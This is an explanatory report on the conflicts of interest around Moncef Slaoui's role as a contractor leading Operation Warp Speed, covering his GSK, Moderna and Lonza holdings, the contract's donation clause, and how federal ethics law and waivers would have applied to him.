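# Conflicts of interest when industry insiders lead government emergency programs

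## Why do emergency programs recruit industry insiders, and what is a conflict of interest?

In May 2020 the United States government was looking for someone to guide a program that would pay companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It wanted someone who had developed vaccines, and most people with that experience had gained it at the kind of company the program would pay. It chose Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine development at the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which was working on a COVID-19 vaccine with the French company Sanofi. Slaoui refused to sell his GSK shares, saying, "I won't leave those shares because that's my retirement" (ProPublica, *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company*). Rather than turn him down, the government accepted a scientific leader with money in one of the competitors. It engaged him under a purchase contract, not as an employee,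 so that the ethics rules for federal officials did not apply.

Slaoui was an industry insider, meaning someone who works for, recently worked for, or holds a stake in firms that a government program will fund, buy from or restrain. Governments have good reasons to want insiders in an emergency, but the career that gave them the needed experience usually also gave them private ties that worry governments.

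### Operation Warp Speed

The program was Operation Warp Speed, a partnership of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense that President Trump announced on May 15, 2020. Its goal, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, was to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, the first by January 2021, as part of a wider effort that included treatments and tests. It paid for factories and doses before trials had shown that any vaccine worked, so the public carried much of the financial risk of failure. The administration introduced it as a $10 billion program. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *The Funding* later put the figure at $20 billion or more by mid-March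 2021. Slaoui led the science as chief adviser. Gustave Perna, a four-star Army general who had spent his career in procurement and logistics, was chief operating officer.

### Why governments turn to insiders

Alex Azar, the Secretary of HHS, asked several people in biotechnology whom he should hire. One of them, the former Genentech chief executive Art Levinson, told him that the country's problems were execution and manufacturing, not discovery (Nocera and McLean, 2023). The government already had capable scientists and regulators, and two of its own officials, Peter Marks of the Food and Drug Administration and Robert Kadlec of HHS, had drafted the original plan. But the government also needed someone who had taken vaccines from the laboratory through trials and into mass production, which happens almost entirely inside companies. Slaoui had supervised seven vaccines through development.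 To run manufacturing, the program took on Carlo de Notaristefani, who had led production at the drugmakers Bristol Myers Squibb and Teva.

Even without Slaoui, the program might have had a leader with industry ties. The press had named Elias Zerhouni as the front-runner, and Endpoints News' *It's Moncef Slaoui. Trump administration settles on ex-GSK vaccines chief* describes Zerhouni as a veteran of both the National Institutes of Health and Sanofi, GSK's partner.

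A government that lacks this experience also struggles to judge what companies tell it. In the spring of 2020, Azar called the chief executive of Johnson & Johnson, to which an HHS agency had just promised $456 million, and learned that the company planned to start its first human trials in September. According to Nocera and McLean, Azar realized that the agency had built no incentive for speed into the deal, and began to wonder what the government was getting for its money. Johnson & Johnson started the trials in late July, which suggests that there was slack in the schedule, though it doesn't prove that anyone in government found it. A person who has run vaccine trials is better placed to look for such slack.

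Emergency programs also recruit insiders because they have little time. James Greenwood, a former head of the biotechnology industry's trade association, first called Slaoui in April. Slaoui was interviewed on May 11 and stood beside the president in the Rose Garden four days later. No government can train a vaccine developer that quickly. GAO found that vaccine plants also had difficulty hiring and training people with the right skills, and the program asked for 16 Defense Department staff to work in quality control at two of them.

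Insiders can also get candid answers from firms that have reason to be wary of government. In 2014 GSK's vaccine division dropped its other work to develop an Ebola vaccine, but governments lost interest once the outbreak subsided. Slaoui had run that effort, so he knew the company's grievance firsthand. In 2020 Pfizer feared that a partnership with Washington would slow it down. In the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020), Slaoui described calling Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, at four or five in the morning and seeing the company's teams cooperate at once, without "10,000 discussions". Slaoui had an interest in presenting the relationship as productive, but it is plausible that a chief executive would take such a call more readily from a former peer than from a career official, and ethics rules exist partly because of that closeness.

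### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could influence how a person carries out a public duty, whether or not it does. In a widely used definition from medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a person's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, which in Warp Speed was to get effective vaccines quickly and in quantity. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends. Most of these are legitimate. A retired executive's shares in his old company, for example, are not a concern until he also gains power over that company's fortunes.

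A conflict of interest is different from bias and corruption, though people often confuse the three. If an official who owns shares in a vaccine company is asked to choose between that company and a rival, she has a conflict of interest from the moment she receives the task. If the shares lead her, without her noticing, to judge the company's trial data more favorably than the rival's, she is biased. If she knowingly steers the contract to raise the share price, she is corrupt. An investigator can establish the conflict from a list of her holdings and a description of her job, but has to find out how she reasoned or what she intended to establish bias or corruption. She may have the conflict and still decide properly, and a colleague who owns no shares may be biased toward a technique he has spent his career on.

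Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation of misconduct. When critics raised Slaoui's position, he replied in part that he had always held himself to the highest ethical standards, in a statement quoted in NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges*. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether he had a conflict.

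The National Academies give several reasons for judging a conflict of interest by a person's position rather than by the decisions they made. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Even people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after it has caused harm. Many decisions are close, with good reasons on each side, so a distorted choice can look just like an honest one. The public may also reject a sound decision if the person who made it stood to profit. This has practical consequences for a vaccine, which protects a population only if people agree to take it.

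Some of an insider's interests are much easier to see and remove than others. Current financial holdings, such as shares and stock options, are the simplest case because an official can list them, an ethics office can value them and a broker can sell them. US law concentrates on such interests because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains, a personal stake could sway an official "even subtly or unconsciously". The National Academies add that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other motives, but is easier to measure and therefore easier to regulate fairly.

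Future income is harder to identify than current investments, because an official's hopes for a job, board seat or consulting work after leaving government do not appear on a brokerage statement. Federal restrictions apply to an official who is negotiating for a job with a company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023). An official who only wants to stay on good terms with the industry is not yet negotiating, so those restrictions would not apply on that basis.

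Loyalty to former colleagues leaves even less evidence. Slaoui had spent about three decades at GSK, and a person can want former colleagues to succeed without owning shares in their company. The rules on past employers are limited, and some depend on payments rather than personal ties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), for instance, an employee who received an extraordinary payment from a former employer before joining the government must stay out of that employer's matters for two years, unless the agency waives the rule.

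Shared beliefs are the most awkward kind of industry tie because they are hard to tell apart from expertise. Warp Speed did not back any vaccine made from whole, inactivated virus, the approach that several Chinese developers were taking. Slaoui told Science (2020) that he thought such vaccines carried safety risks and that he would have made the same choice at his old company. He had no obvious financial reason to say so, and he may well have been right. He was also applying in public office a judgment he had formed in industry, which is what the government had recruited him to do. His confidence in messenger RNA vaccines also came from industry, through his time on the board of Moderna, and the results supported it. The two vaccines that regulators authorized in December 2020 both used the technology and showed about 95 percent efficacy. A belief is not strictly an interest, and it cannot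 be divested like stock. Programs can instead protect against shared beliefs by including colleagues who trained elsewhere and by funding several technologies at once, as Warp Speed did.

### The four standard remedies

For interests that rules can reach, US practice relies on disclosure, recusal, divestiture and waiver.

Financial disclosure is a report of a person's holdings, positions and income. For example, an official who will approve research grants lists her shares in a drug company, and her agency's ethics officer compares the list with her duties. Some reports are open to the public, but most go only to ethics officials. In 2021 there were 29,141 public filers and 342,892 confidential ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Disclosure lets someone else act on a financial interest but does not remove it. It can also be slow for an emergency. A new employee has 30 days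 to file, and the ethics officer has 60 days to review the report. In the 90 days after Slaoui's appointment, Warp Speed announced agreements worth up to about $8 billion with Novavax, Pfizer, Sanofi and GSK, Johnson & Johnson, and Moderna.

Recusal means staying out of a matter in which one has an interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualifying financial interests* gives the example of an employee whose own company bids for a library computer contract. The employee leaves that contract to others and continues the rest of the job.

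Divestiture means selling or giving up the holding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests* gives the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine maker and is being considered for promotion to a post developing a new fighter plane. The Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of the promotion. The seller may be able to defer the capital gains tax. Putting the shares in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages them, does not immediately remove the conflict. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, the original assets still pose a conflict until the trustee has sold them or reduced them below $1,000, because the owner knows what went into the trust.

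A waiver is written permission to act despite the interest. Agencies generally consider one only when neither recusal nor divestiture is reasonable. For example, an engineer might own a share of a family partnership that she cannot sell, and be the only person on staff who can do the work. Her agency could then decide, on the record, that it needs her despite the interest.

Recusal is usually the least painful of these, but it doesn't work when the person leads the whole program. The agency must be able to separate the conflicted matter from the rest of the job and give it to someone else, and neither was possible with Slaoui's work. In Nocera and McLean's account, he ended an argument over which vaccines to support by announcing the technologies and the seven companies himself, and only the choice of AstraZeneca was not fully his. He then set the terms for each company, including $2.1 billion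 for the vaccine that Sanofi was developing with GSK.

Slaoui's recusal from that one deal would not have helped much, because the vaccines competed with one another. Funding for Novavax, whose vaccine used the same protein technology as the Sanofi and GSK candidate, changed GSK's prospects, and decisions about trial schedules or scarce raw materials could too. Slaoui could not have avoided every decision that affected GSK and still led Warp Speed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency may order an employee to sell a financial interest when recusal would keep the employee from work central to the post, or when no one else can readily do that work.

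Slaoui told Science that General Perna was "the ultimate decision-maker". If so, Slaoui's conflict was somewhat smaller than his prominence suggested, although an adviser whose recommendations are nearly always accepted has much the same influence as the person who signs the decisions. Under the rules, an official in his position would normally have had to sell his conflicting shares, which Slaoui had refused to do, or, if he did not sell, get a waiver for which a named superior would be accountable. Because the administration hired him as a contractor, it needed neither the sale nor the waiver.

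The same question arises for AI because frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, have much of the knowledge a government would need in an AI emergency. Such an emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system or its misuse threatens serious harm. Officials would have hours or weeks to act, and they would be seeking help from people whose shares, friendships and future jobs are tied to the companies the government might have to restrain.

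## What did Moncef Slaoui own, and on what terms did he serve?

Slaoui said he received the offer on May 6, 2020, when he met Alex Azar. HHS declined to confirm that date for KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed’s Quest to Defeat COVID*. A week earlier, on April 29, Moderna, where Slaoui was a director, had granted him options to buy another 18,270 of its shares. He said he was not in discussions with the government at the time. James Greenwood first called him, also in April, but that call was not a government offer. Slaoui's statement may therefore well be true, though he could already have known that he was a possible candidate. If he remembered the date of the offer correctly, the May 11 interview that Nocera and McLean describe came after it.

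Slaoui had been on Moderna's board since July 2017 (Moderna, 2017). On April 16, 2020, the federal government awarded the company up to $483 million for its COVID-19 vaccine. Accountable.US's *Slaoui has received over $13.5 million from major drug companies since 2016* reports that shareholders of Lonza, a contract manufacturer, elected him to its board on April 28. Three days later, Moderna and Lonza announced a ten-year agreement under which Lonza would make Moderna's vaccine. So when Azar made his offer, Slaoui was a director of both companies and owned shares in GSK, which was working on a competing vaccine.

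President Trump announced Slaoui's appointment on May 15, and Moderna (2020) reported to securities regulators that he left its board the same day. His statement of holdings for HHS is dated May 16, and his contract took effect on May 18. NPR found that the contract listed several board seats. FDAnews' *New 'Vaccine Czar' Must Disclose Holdings and Conflicts of Interest* identified other seats he was keeping, as did four Democrats in Congress: Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), together with Katie Porter.

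| Company | Slaoui's interest in May 2020 | What he did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Board seat and 137,168 stock options, or 155,438 with the April grant | Resigned on May 15; sold on May 19 or 20 |
| GSK | Shares worth just under $10 million | Kept them |
| Lonza | Board seat and securities of unknown value | Resigned; accounts of the securities conflict |
| Medicxi, a venture capital firm | Partnership | Kept it |
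| Galvani Bioelectronics, owned by GSK and Verily | Chairmanship | Kept it |
| SutroVax, a developer of pneumonia vaccines | Board seat | Kept it |
| Divide & Conquer and Monopteros, cancer drug developers | Board seats | Said he would keep them |
| Artizan and Clasado, developers of intestinal treatments | Board seats | Said he would resign |
| ViceBio | Board seat | Unclear |
| Brii Biosciences | Advisory post | Resigned |

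### The Moderna options

Press estimates of Slaoui's stake in Moderna ranged from $7 million to $12.4 million. He held stock options rather than shares. An option lets its holder buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder gains only the difference between that price and the market price.

Reporters counted different numbers of options. Moderna had granted Slaoui 137,168 between 2018 and early 2020, and the April grant brought the total to 155,438, close to the 156,000 that the Los Angeles Times reported. Slaoui said the April options lapsed when he left the board, so KFF Health News left them out of its main estimate, though it calculated that they would have been worth more than $330,000 on May 14.

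Reporters also valued the options differently. The $12.4 million was the market price of all the shares he had a right to buy, which ABC News called the "shares underlying stock options". KFF Health News subtracted what he would have paid for them and arrived at about $7 million on May 14, $9.1 million on May 18 and $8 million on May 20. These lower figures are the better measure of what he stood to make. The two methods are consistent. Dividing $12.4 million by 155,438 gives a share price of about $80, and dividing $9.1 million by 137,168 gives a gain of about $66 per option, so he would have paid about $13 a share on average.

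Even those figures may be too high, because companies usually release a director's options in stages, and a director who leaves early loses any not yet released. *Trump’s vaccine czar has vast ties to drug industry, posing possible conflicts* (2020), a New York Times report reprinted by Gulf News, cites an estimate by the pay research firm Equilar that Slaoui would forfeit 73,000 options, worth $4.2 million, by stepping down from Moderna's board. If Equilar was right, he had only about 82,000 left to sell.

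Slaoui still held his Moderna options over the weekend after his appointment. In the Rose Garden on Friday, May 15, he had said that seeing "early data from a clinical trial" made him more confident that a vaccine would arrive by the end of the year. He did not name the company. On Monday morning, Moderna released partial results from its first trial, and its shares rose 20 percent. That day Moderna said that Slaoui was divesting, and HHS said the sale would take effect on Tuesday morning. The New York Times reported that he sold on Tuesday, May 19, but HHS later told KFF Health News that the date was May 20.

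Slaoui promised to donate to cancer research any increase in the value of his Moderna options between the evening of May 14 and their sale. Based on KFF Health News' figures, that increase was about $1 million if he sold on May 20. He would keep any earlier gains, including any from the jump in Moderna's share price after the federal award in April.

No public filing confirms the sale. Directors of a listed company must report their trades in its shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Slaoui had left the board a few days before he sold, so he did not have to report the sale, experts in securities law told KFF Health News. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance specialist, said one might expect the duty to continue for about a year after a director leaves, but it does not. HHS declined to provide documents showing the sale. Moderna and HHS both said the sale took place, and there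 is no particular reason to doubt them, but their statements are the only public evidence of its date, and the price is not public.

### The GlaxoSmithKline shares

Slaoui's stake in GSK was simpler, though reporters disagreed about its size too. According to KFF Health News, he held nearly 500,000 shares when he retired from the company in 2017. Equilar counted about 240,000 shares and share equivalents. The counts probably differ because GSK's shares trade in two forms. According to the company's annual filing with US regulators, the *20-F*, each American share represents two ordinary ones, so 240,000 American shares would be 480,000 ordinary shares. The holding was worth just under $10 million, or about $41 per American share. FDAnews valued it at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is almost certainly a mistake.

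Slaoui told the New York Times that he had worked for GSK for 29 years and had "never sold a single share of any company in my life". He had told the administration that he could not take the job if he had to sell his shares. In an October interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he said he wanted the dividends because he did not trade in the market and valued a steady income. Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal and Representative Katie Porter called this "a stunning admission" in an October 29 letter to him. In their view, a man who lived on GSK's dividends might be unwilling, consciously or not, to make a decision that threatened that income.

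While Slaoui held GSK shares, Warp Speed made its largest vaccine award up to that time to GSK and its partner, Sanofi. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020), a House panel led by the Democrat James Clyburn, listed the dates in an August 12 letter to Slaoui. The press reported on June 3 that Moderna was among the program's finalists. Moderna received another $472 million on July 26, after Slaoui had sold all his shares in the company. Sanofi and GSK secured their agreement for up to $2.1 billion on July 31.

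### Lonza, Medicxi and the boards he kept

Slaoui's interest in Lonza became public only in September, when the House subcommittee published his statement of holdings. According to ProPublica, HHS had previously said that he had no stock in any other company involved in COVID-19 products. Yet on May 16 he had listed securities in three such companies, Moderna, GSK and Lonza. ProPublica reported that he had left Lonza's board but kept the shares. HHS wrote to Clyburn on September 23 that he had left the board before he received any equity. The accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Slaoui had listed stock that Lonza owed him as a new director but that he never received. He had been on the board for about three weeks, so the amount was probably small, but Lonza's business depended partly on Moderna's success.

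Slaoui remained a partner at Medicxi, a venture capital firm that invested in biotechnology companies, several of which were working on COVID-19 treatments or vaccines. Medicxi's investors included GSK and a division of Johnson & Johnson, another vaccine developer that Warp Speed was funding. The value of his partnership is not public. A senior HHS official told the New York Times that the administration had reviewed Slaoui's affiliations and in several cases found no conflict, because his role had nothing to do with the coronavirus or the company had no product against it. That test makes sense for a company developing cancer drugs, but it is less reassuring for Galvani, which GSK partly owned, or for SutroVax, a vaccine company that might one day want the same factories, partners or government buyers.

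### The contract

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a part of HHS, did not contract with Slaoui directly but bought his services through Advanced Decision Vectors (ADV), a consulting firm in Alexandria, Virginia, that already worked for federal agencies. The award notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *HHS Consulting Services* (2020), lists an award of $690,908.96 dated May 17. NIH chose ADV without competition, under an exception that required a written justification. The firm was to provide expert advice on developing and mass-producing COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests, and on coordination among the health agencies.

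Slaoui's pay was nominal. The administration had said he would receive $1, but the contract HHS released to NPR in October provided for $1,000, plus reasonable food and lodging and economy-class travel. HHS said Slaoui did not intend to bill for the $1,000 and would donate it to NIH if the law required the contractor, Advanced Decision Vectors, to pay him. Most of the contract money did not go to Slaoui. ProPublica's *Advanced Decision Vectors LLC*, a page in its database of federal contracts, shows $611,500 committed by the end of May 2020 and $3.75 million by June 2021. The later sum included other work, such as a campaign to encourage vaccination.

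An addendum to the contract covered conflicts of interest. Its full text appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Financial Holdings and Non-Disclosure Statement* (2020) for Carlo de Notaristefani, Warp Speed's head of manufacturing, who joined through the same contract. The House subcommittee quoted the same donation terms from Slaoui's statement.

The addendum required each adviser to list his board seats. ADV, not HHS, would decide which of those companies were working on COVID-19 products under Warp Speed, and the adviser had to leave their boards within 48 hours of being hired. While he served, he could not join any new board or buy more pharmaceutical securities, though he could accept stock and options for serving on a board that ADV had not ruled out. HHS also stated in the addendum that the advisers were not subject to the Ethics in Government Act or the other provisions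 that govern federal employees.

Advisers could keep their shares in companies working on COVID-19. In return they agreed to give NIH any increase in value "attributable to the government's efforts to combat COVID-19". To separate that increase from ordinary market movements, the addendum used a mutual fund, the Fidelity Select Pharmaceuticals Portfolio, as a benchmark. If one of the adviser's own companies made up more than 5 percent of the fund, the calculation left it out. The intended formula was roughly:

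donation = value at the end − dividends − value at the start × (1 + growth of the fund)

Suppose an adviser's shares were worth $10 million when he started and $12 million when he left, the fund rose 10 percent, and there were no dividends. Shares that kept pace with the fund would have reached $11 million, so he would owe NIH the $1 million difference. If the fund had risen 20 percent, he would owe nothing, even though his shares had gained $2 million.

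The addendum is poorly worded. Read literally, it subtracts only the growth on the original shares ($1 million in the example), not their original value, so the adviser would owe $11 million. HHS did not mean that, since it told the press that Slaoui would donate the amount by which GSK beat the average. The addendum also refers only to the fund's "percentage increase", so it is unclear what an adviser would owe if the fund fell and his shares fell less. This was a practical question, because ProPublica found in September that both GSK and the benchmark had declined since Slaoui started.

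The addendum did not specify who would do the calculation or require anyone to publish the result. Slaoui could make the donation during his lifetime or leave it in his will, and a bequest could wait until "the last death of the employee and his or her spouse". He was 61 and his wife was 50, so NIH might not receive the money for decades. In the meantime he could keep any gain and the income from it.

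The donation clause did not cover stock options, so Slaoui's promise to give away his gain on Moderna came from his and HHS's public statements, not from the formula. The exclusion also let an adviser hold options in a vaccine company throughout his service without having to donate any gain on them.

Lawyers who read the documents disagreed about them. Jacob Frenkel, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told KFF Health News that the agreement was "poorly drafted" and should have barred advisers from exercising options while they served. Franklin Turner, who specializes in government contracts, told NPR that he saw no red flags, though he noted that the description of Slaoui's work was quite short. Turner was comparing the contract with other consultants' contracts, and it may have been ordinary by that standard, but consultants do not usually help lead a program of this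 size.

### The other three advisers

HHS brought in at least three other people from the drug industry through ADV. De Notaristefani owned 665,799 shares in Teva, a maker of generic drugs, in March 2020. He had stepped down as its head of global operations in October 2019, but according to corporate filings he was to stay with the company through June 2020 to help with the transition. He was working for Warp Speed by May, so the two jobs appear to have overlapped. William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, who advised on treatments, had both worked at Pfizer, Erhardt until May 2020 and Harrigan until 2010.

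All three filled out statements of their holdings, dated May 28. The form had one list for companies working on COVID-19 products, and shares in those companies came under the donation clause. A second list was for health companies that "the Government has determined" were not working on such products, and those shares were exempt. De Notaristefani wrote "None" on the first list and Teva on the second.

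In its September 21 letter to ADV, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020) argued that these certifications appeared to be inaccurate. Erhardt and Harrigan had reported holdings in Pfizer, which had been developing a COVID-19 vaccine since March and received an order worth about $1.95 billion in July. Erhardt had also listed Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sold testing materials to the government, and two companies, PhaseBio and Incyte, that were studying possible treatments. Teva made hydroxychloroquine, the antimalarial drug that President Trump was promoting.

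The subcommittee was right that these companies were working on COVID-19, but it quoted only part of the certification. On de Notaristefani's form, the sentence also covers companies that "are otherwise not related to my performance of work under this contract". HHS might have argued that Pfizer's vaccine was unrelated to the work of advisers on treatments, though this would not have covered Erhardt's shares in PhaseBio and Incyte, since he worked on treatments. HHS did not make this argument publicly. It told reporters that its ethics officers had found all three in compliance, according to The Daily World's *Operation Warp Speed advisers held investments in COVID vaccine firms, records show* (2020), and declined to answer ProPublica's questions about the certifications.

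### How the terms became public

A federal employee in Slaoui's position would normally have filed a public report. Slaoui instead submitted his statement to HHS and ADV. Reporters, advocacy groups and members of Congress needed more than five months to obtain the terms of his service.

The New York Times reported most of Slaoui's known holdings on May 20. On May 28 two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and Lower Drug Prices Now, asked the HHS inspector general to determine whether he was really a government employee. The inspector general's office turned them down on July 13, and on July 31 it added that it had no authority to reclassify him, according to Holman and Jorge's *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*. The groups then took the question to the federal personnel office.

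Peter Marks, the Food and Drug Administration official who had helped devise Warp Speed, stepped aside as its lead vaccine specialist soon after Slaoui arrived. Senior officials said he did so partly because of what he saw as Slaoui's potential conflicts of interest, according to The New York Times' *Chief Vaccine Scientist Will Not Be Forced to Disclose Pharmaceutical Stocks* (2020).

The congressional inquiries came from Democrats. On June 15 Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal wrote to Azar to demand that HHS make Slaoui a government employee. HHS answered on July 30 that the contract contained "robust" provisions on conflicts of interest, but would not show them the contract or quote those provisions. In an HHS podcast the next day, Slaoui said he was amazed at being "attacked on a personal basis" and that the questions took energy away from the vaccine work. Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal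 (2020) wrote to Azar again on August 24 to ask for the contract. HHS and ADV had not responded to the August letters by late October.

Clyburn's subcommittee obtained more information. It had asked ADV for documents on August 12, and on September 2 the firm's lawyer sent 18 pages listing the four advisers' holdings. Six days later the lawyer said ADV would produce nothing more without a subpoena, because it had signed non-disclosure agreements. The subcommittee published the statements later in September, revealing the Lonza entry and the clause about the last death. Clyburn threatened a subpoena, and on October 27 he met Slaoui, who promised to provide information about his interests.

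On October 29 Warren and Porter asked the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which oversees federal purchasing, to review how ADV had won the contract and whether HHS had misclassified the advisers. Their letter requested a reply by November 19 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). No outcome appears to be public. When NPR asked HHS about this round of letters, the department finally released the contract. A White House spokesman called the letters "false, politically motivated attacks". Slaoui, however, said he agreed with the need to be transparent about potential conflicts.

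Slaoui left in early 2021, around the change of administration. His contract was due to end that March. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he made the donations he had promised. HHS had named neither a recipient nor a deadline for the gift to cancer research. He would have owed NIH a payment on his GSK shares only if they had outperformed the benchmark by the day he finished, and the contract would have let him leave that payment to his estate.

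## How did being a contractor keep him outside federal ethics law?

If Slaoui had been a government employee, he could have owned GSK shares, but it would have been a crime for him to advise on an award to GSK while he owned them. That prohibition does not apply to contractors, and HHS had contracted for Slaoui's services through the consulting firm ADV. He was therefore exempt only if he really was a contractor. HHS said he was, his critics disagreed, and no court or agency appears to have publicly settled the question.

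### The conflict-of-interest statute

The law is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which appears in full in the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*. An official violates it if she participates "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest, even if her decision was sound and she gained nothing from it.

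The statute applies to officers and employees of the executive branch, including temporary ones, and to the directors and staff of the Federal Reserve banks. It does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, and it does not mention contractors.

An official can participate in a matter without signing a contract, by making a recommendation, investigating, or through "the rendering of advice". If Slaoui had been an employee, it would have been no defense that others made the final decisions. He told Kara Swisher in an October 2020 interview, which NPR quoted, "I'm not a decision-maker. But of course, there is significant influence."

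A particular matter is a specific piece of government business, such as a contract, an application or a claim. When Congress rewrote the conflict laws in the early 1960s, a House committee explained that the word "particular" limited a related section to "a specific case or matter and not to a general area of activity", according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Report to the President and to Congressional Committees* (2006). By that reading, an employee with GSK shares could probably have helped set a national target for vaccinations, but she could not have advised on the July 31 agreement with Sanofi and GSK. The choice of which vaccine technologies to fund is harder to classify, because it sounds like general policy but in practice concerned seven companies.

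Besides the official's own financial interests, the law counts those of her spouse, minor children and general partners, of any organization she serves as an officer, director or employee, and of anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. Even without the GSK shares, Slaoui would have had to treat the interests of Galvani Bioelectronics, as its chairman, and SutroVax, as a director, as his own. If his partnership at the venture capital firm Medicxi was a general one, his partners' interests would have counted too.

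Under section 216 of the same title, an official who violates section 208 faces a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful. The government can also sue for a civil penalty or ask a court to order the official to stop.

### Two waivers with different tests

An official with a conflicting interest may still participate if she first obtains a waiver. Section 208 provides for two main kinds.

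Any employee can seek a waiver under subsection (b)(1). She describes the matter and discloses her interest to the official who appointed her. To grant the waiver, that official must determine, in writing and in advance, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise her work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*, the official may consider how much the government needs her, how important her role is, how much discretion she has, and whether changing her duties would help. But the official must still decide whether the interest is likely to affect her work, and the government's need for her does not make that less likely.

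Under subsection (b)(3), the appointing official can grant a waiver after reviewing the person's financial disclosure report and certifying that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. This waiver is available only to temporary employees who serve on a federal advisory committee, a panel that gives an agency outside advice. Congress was evidently willing to accept a larger conflict from one member of a panel than from an official running a program.

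An agency must give a copy of either waiver to anyone who asks, though it may withhold information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

Neither waiver suited Slaoui. He was not joining an advisory committee, so HHS could not have granted a waiver just because it needed him. Under (b)(1), an official would have had to state that nearly $10 million in GSK shares was unlikely to affect his work, which included advising on GSK's award. Someone might have signed that statement, but it would have been hard to defend, and reporters could have requested a copy.

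### The special government employee

In 1962 Congress created the special government employee, a category for people who serve temporarily, to make it easier to bring in outside experts. The Office of Government Ethics says the restrictions on federal employees had until then been a significant barrier to recruiting skilled experts for short periods.

Section 202 of title 18 defines a special government employee as an officer or employee whom the government engages for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Part of a day counts as a full day, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Links to Other Ethics Guidance*. Before the person starts, the hiring agency estimates in good faith how many days they will work.

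Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, and they must also disclose their finances. The rules on outside pay and work are looser for them than for regular employees. They may accept a private salary for their government work, which paid regular employees may not do. Regular employees generally may not represent private clients before any federal agency. Special government employees are barred from doing so only in matters they have personally worked on and, once they have served more than 60 days in a year, in matters pending in their own department.

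Craig Holman of Public Citizen and Margarida Jorge of Lower Drug Prices Now overstated these exemptions in their first complaint about Slaoui, *COVID-19 Vaccine Czar Moncef Slaoui Should Be Classified as a Special Government Employee* (Holman and Jorge, 2020). They wrote that special government employees are usually exempt from the limits on what officials do after leaving. But the permanent ban in section 207 covers these employees, so they may never lobby the government for someone else on a contract or other specific case in which they took a substantial part. Those who serve less than 60 days in their last year are exempt only from a separate one-year ban on lobbying their old department.

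### What makes someone an employee

A person called a contractor may still be a federal officer or employee under the law. Under sections 2104 and 2105 of title 5, a person is a federal officer or employee if a federal official appoints her, she performs a federal function under authority of law, and a federal official supervises her. Government lawyers have used this test for the conflict-of-interest statutes because those statutes do not define "employee".

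The most useful guide to applying it is *Conflict of Interest* (1977), a Justice Department opinion about an adviser to President Carter whom it calls "Mr. A". John Harmon wrote it as acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. Mr. A spoke to the president by telephone almost every day about a wide range of policies. Harmon concluded that these conversations did not make Mr. A an employee, any more than Rosalynn Carter became one by discussing government business with her husband.

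But Mr. A had also begun calling and chairing meetings of officials from several agencies, and he had taken on much of the coordination of the administration's work on one social issue. Harmon considered this "quite clearly" a governmental function and wrote that the government should formally appoint Mr. A to do it and have him take an oath of office. He would be a special government employee if the government expected him to spend 130 days or less on that work in the coming year, and a regular employee if it expected more.

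Scott Gottlieb and Mark McClellan, both former heads of the Food and Drug Administration, had roles closer to Mr. A's informal one. They informally advised the government on its COVID-19 response while sitting on the boards of Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, respectively, according to KFF Health News. Under Harmon's reasoning, their advice alone would not have made them employees. Slaoui's job was more like Mr. A's meetings and coordination work, because he had a title, a defined task and a program to lead.

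Harmon also explained how to tell an employee from a contractor. Someone who uses her own judgment and resources to conduct a study, then gives the agency the results, is probably a contractor. Someone who works on government premises, takes direction from government staff and does work that employees normally do is probably an employee. He acknowledged that the difference was one of degree.

HHS's strongest argument was that it had never appointed Slaoui to any position, and that his agreement was with ADV. Harmon, however, thought that a person might count as an employee without a formal appointment if the parties had skipped that step to avoid the conflict-of-interest laws. Slaoui had said he could not take the job if he had to sell his GSK shares, and he then received terms that let him keep them. This suggests that the parties skipped the appointment to avoid those laws, but it doesn't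 prove it, because HHS also had a reason to want the fastest way of hiring him.

The critics had the better argument on whether Slaoui was performing a federal function, because he was helping to run a government program rather than writing a report that HHS could accept or ignore. Common Dreams' *Trump's Vaccine Chief Picks His Own Former Employer* (2020) quotes Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, as objecting that "you can't have a contractor supervising government officials."

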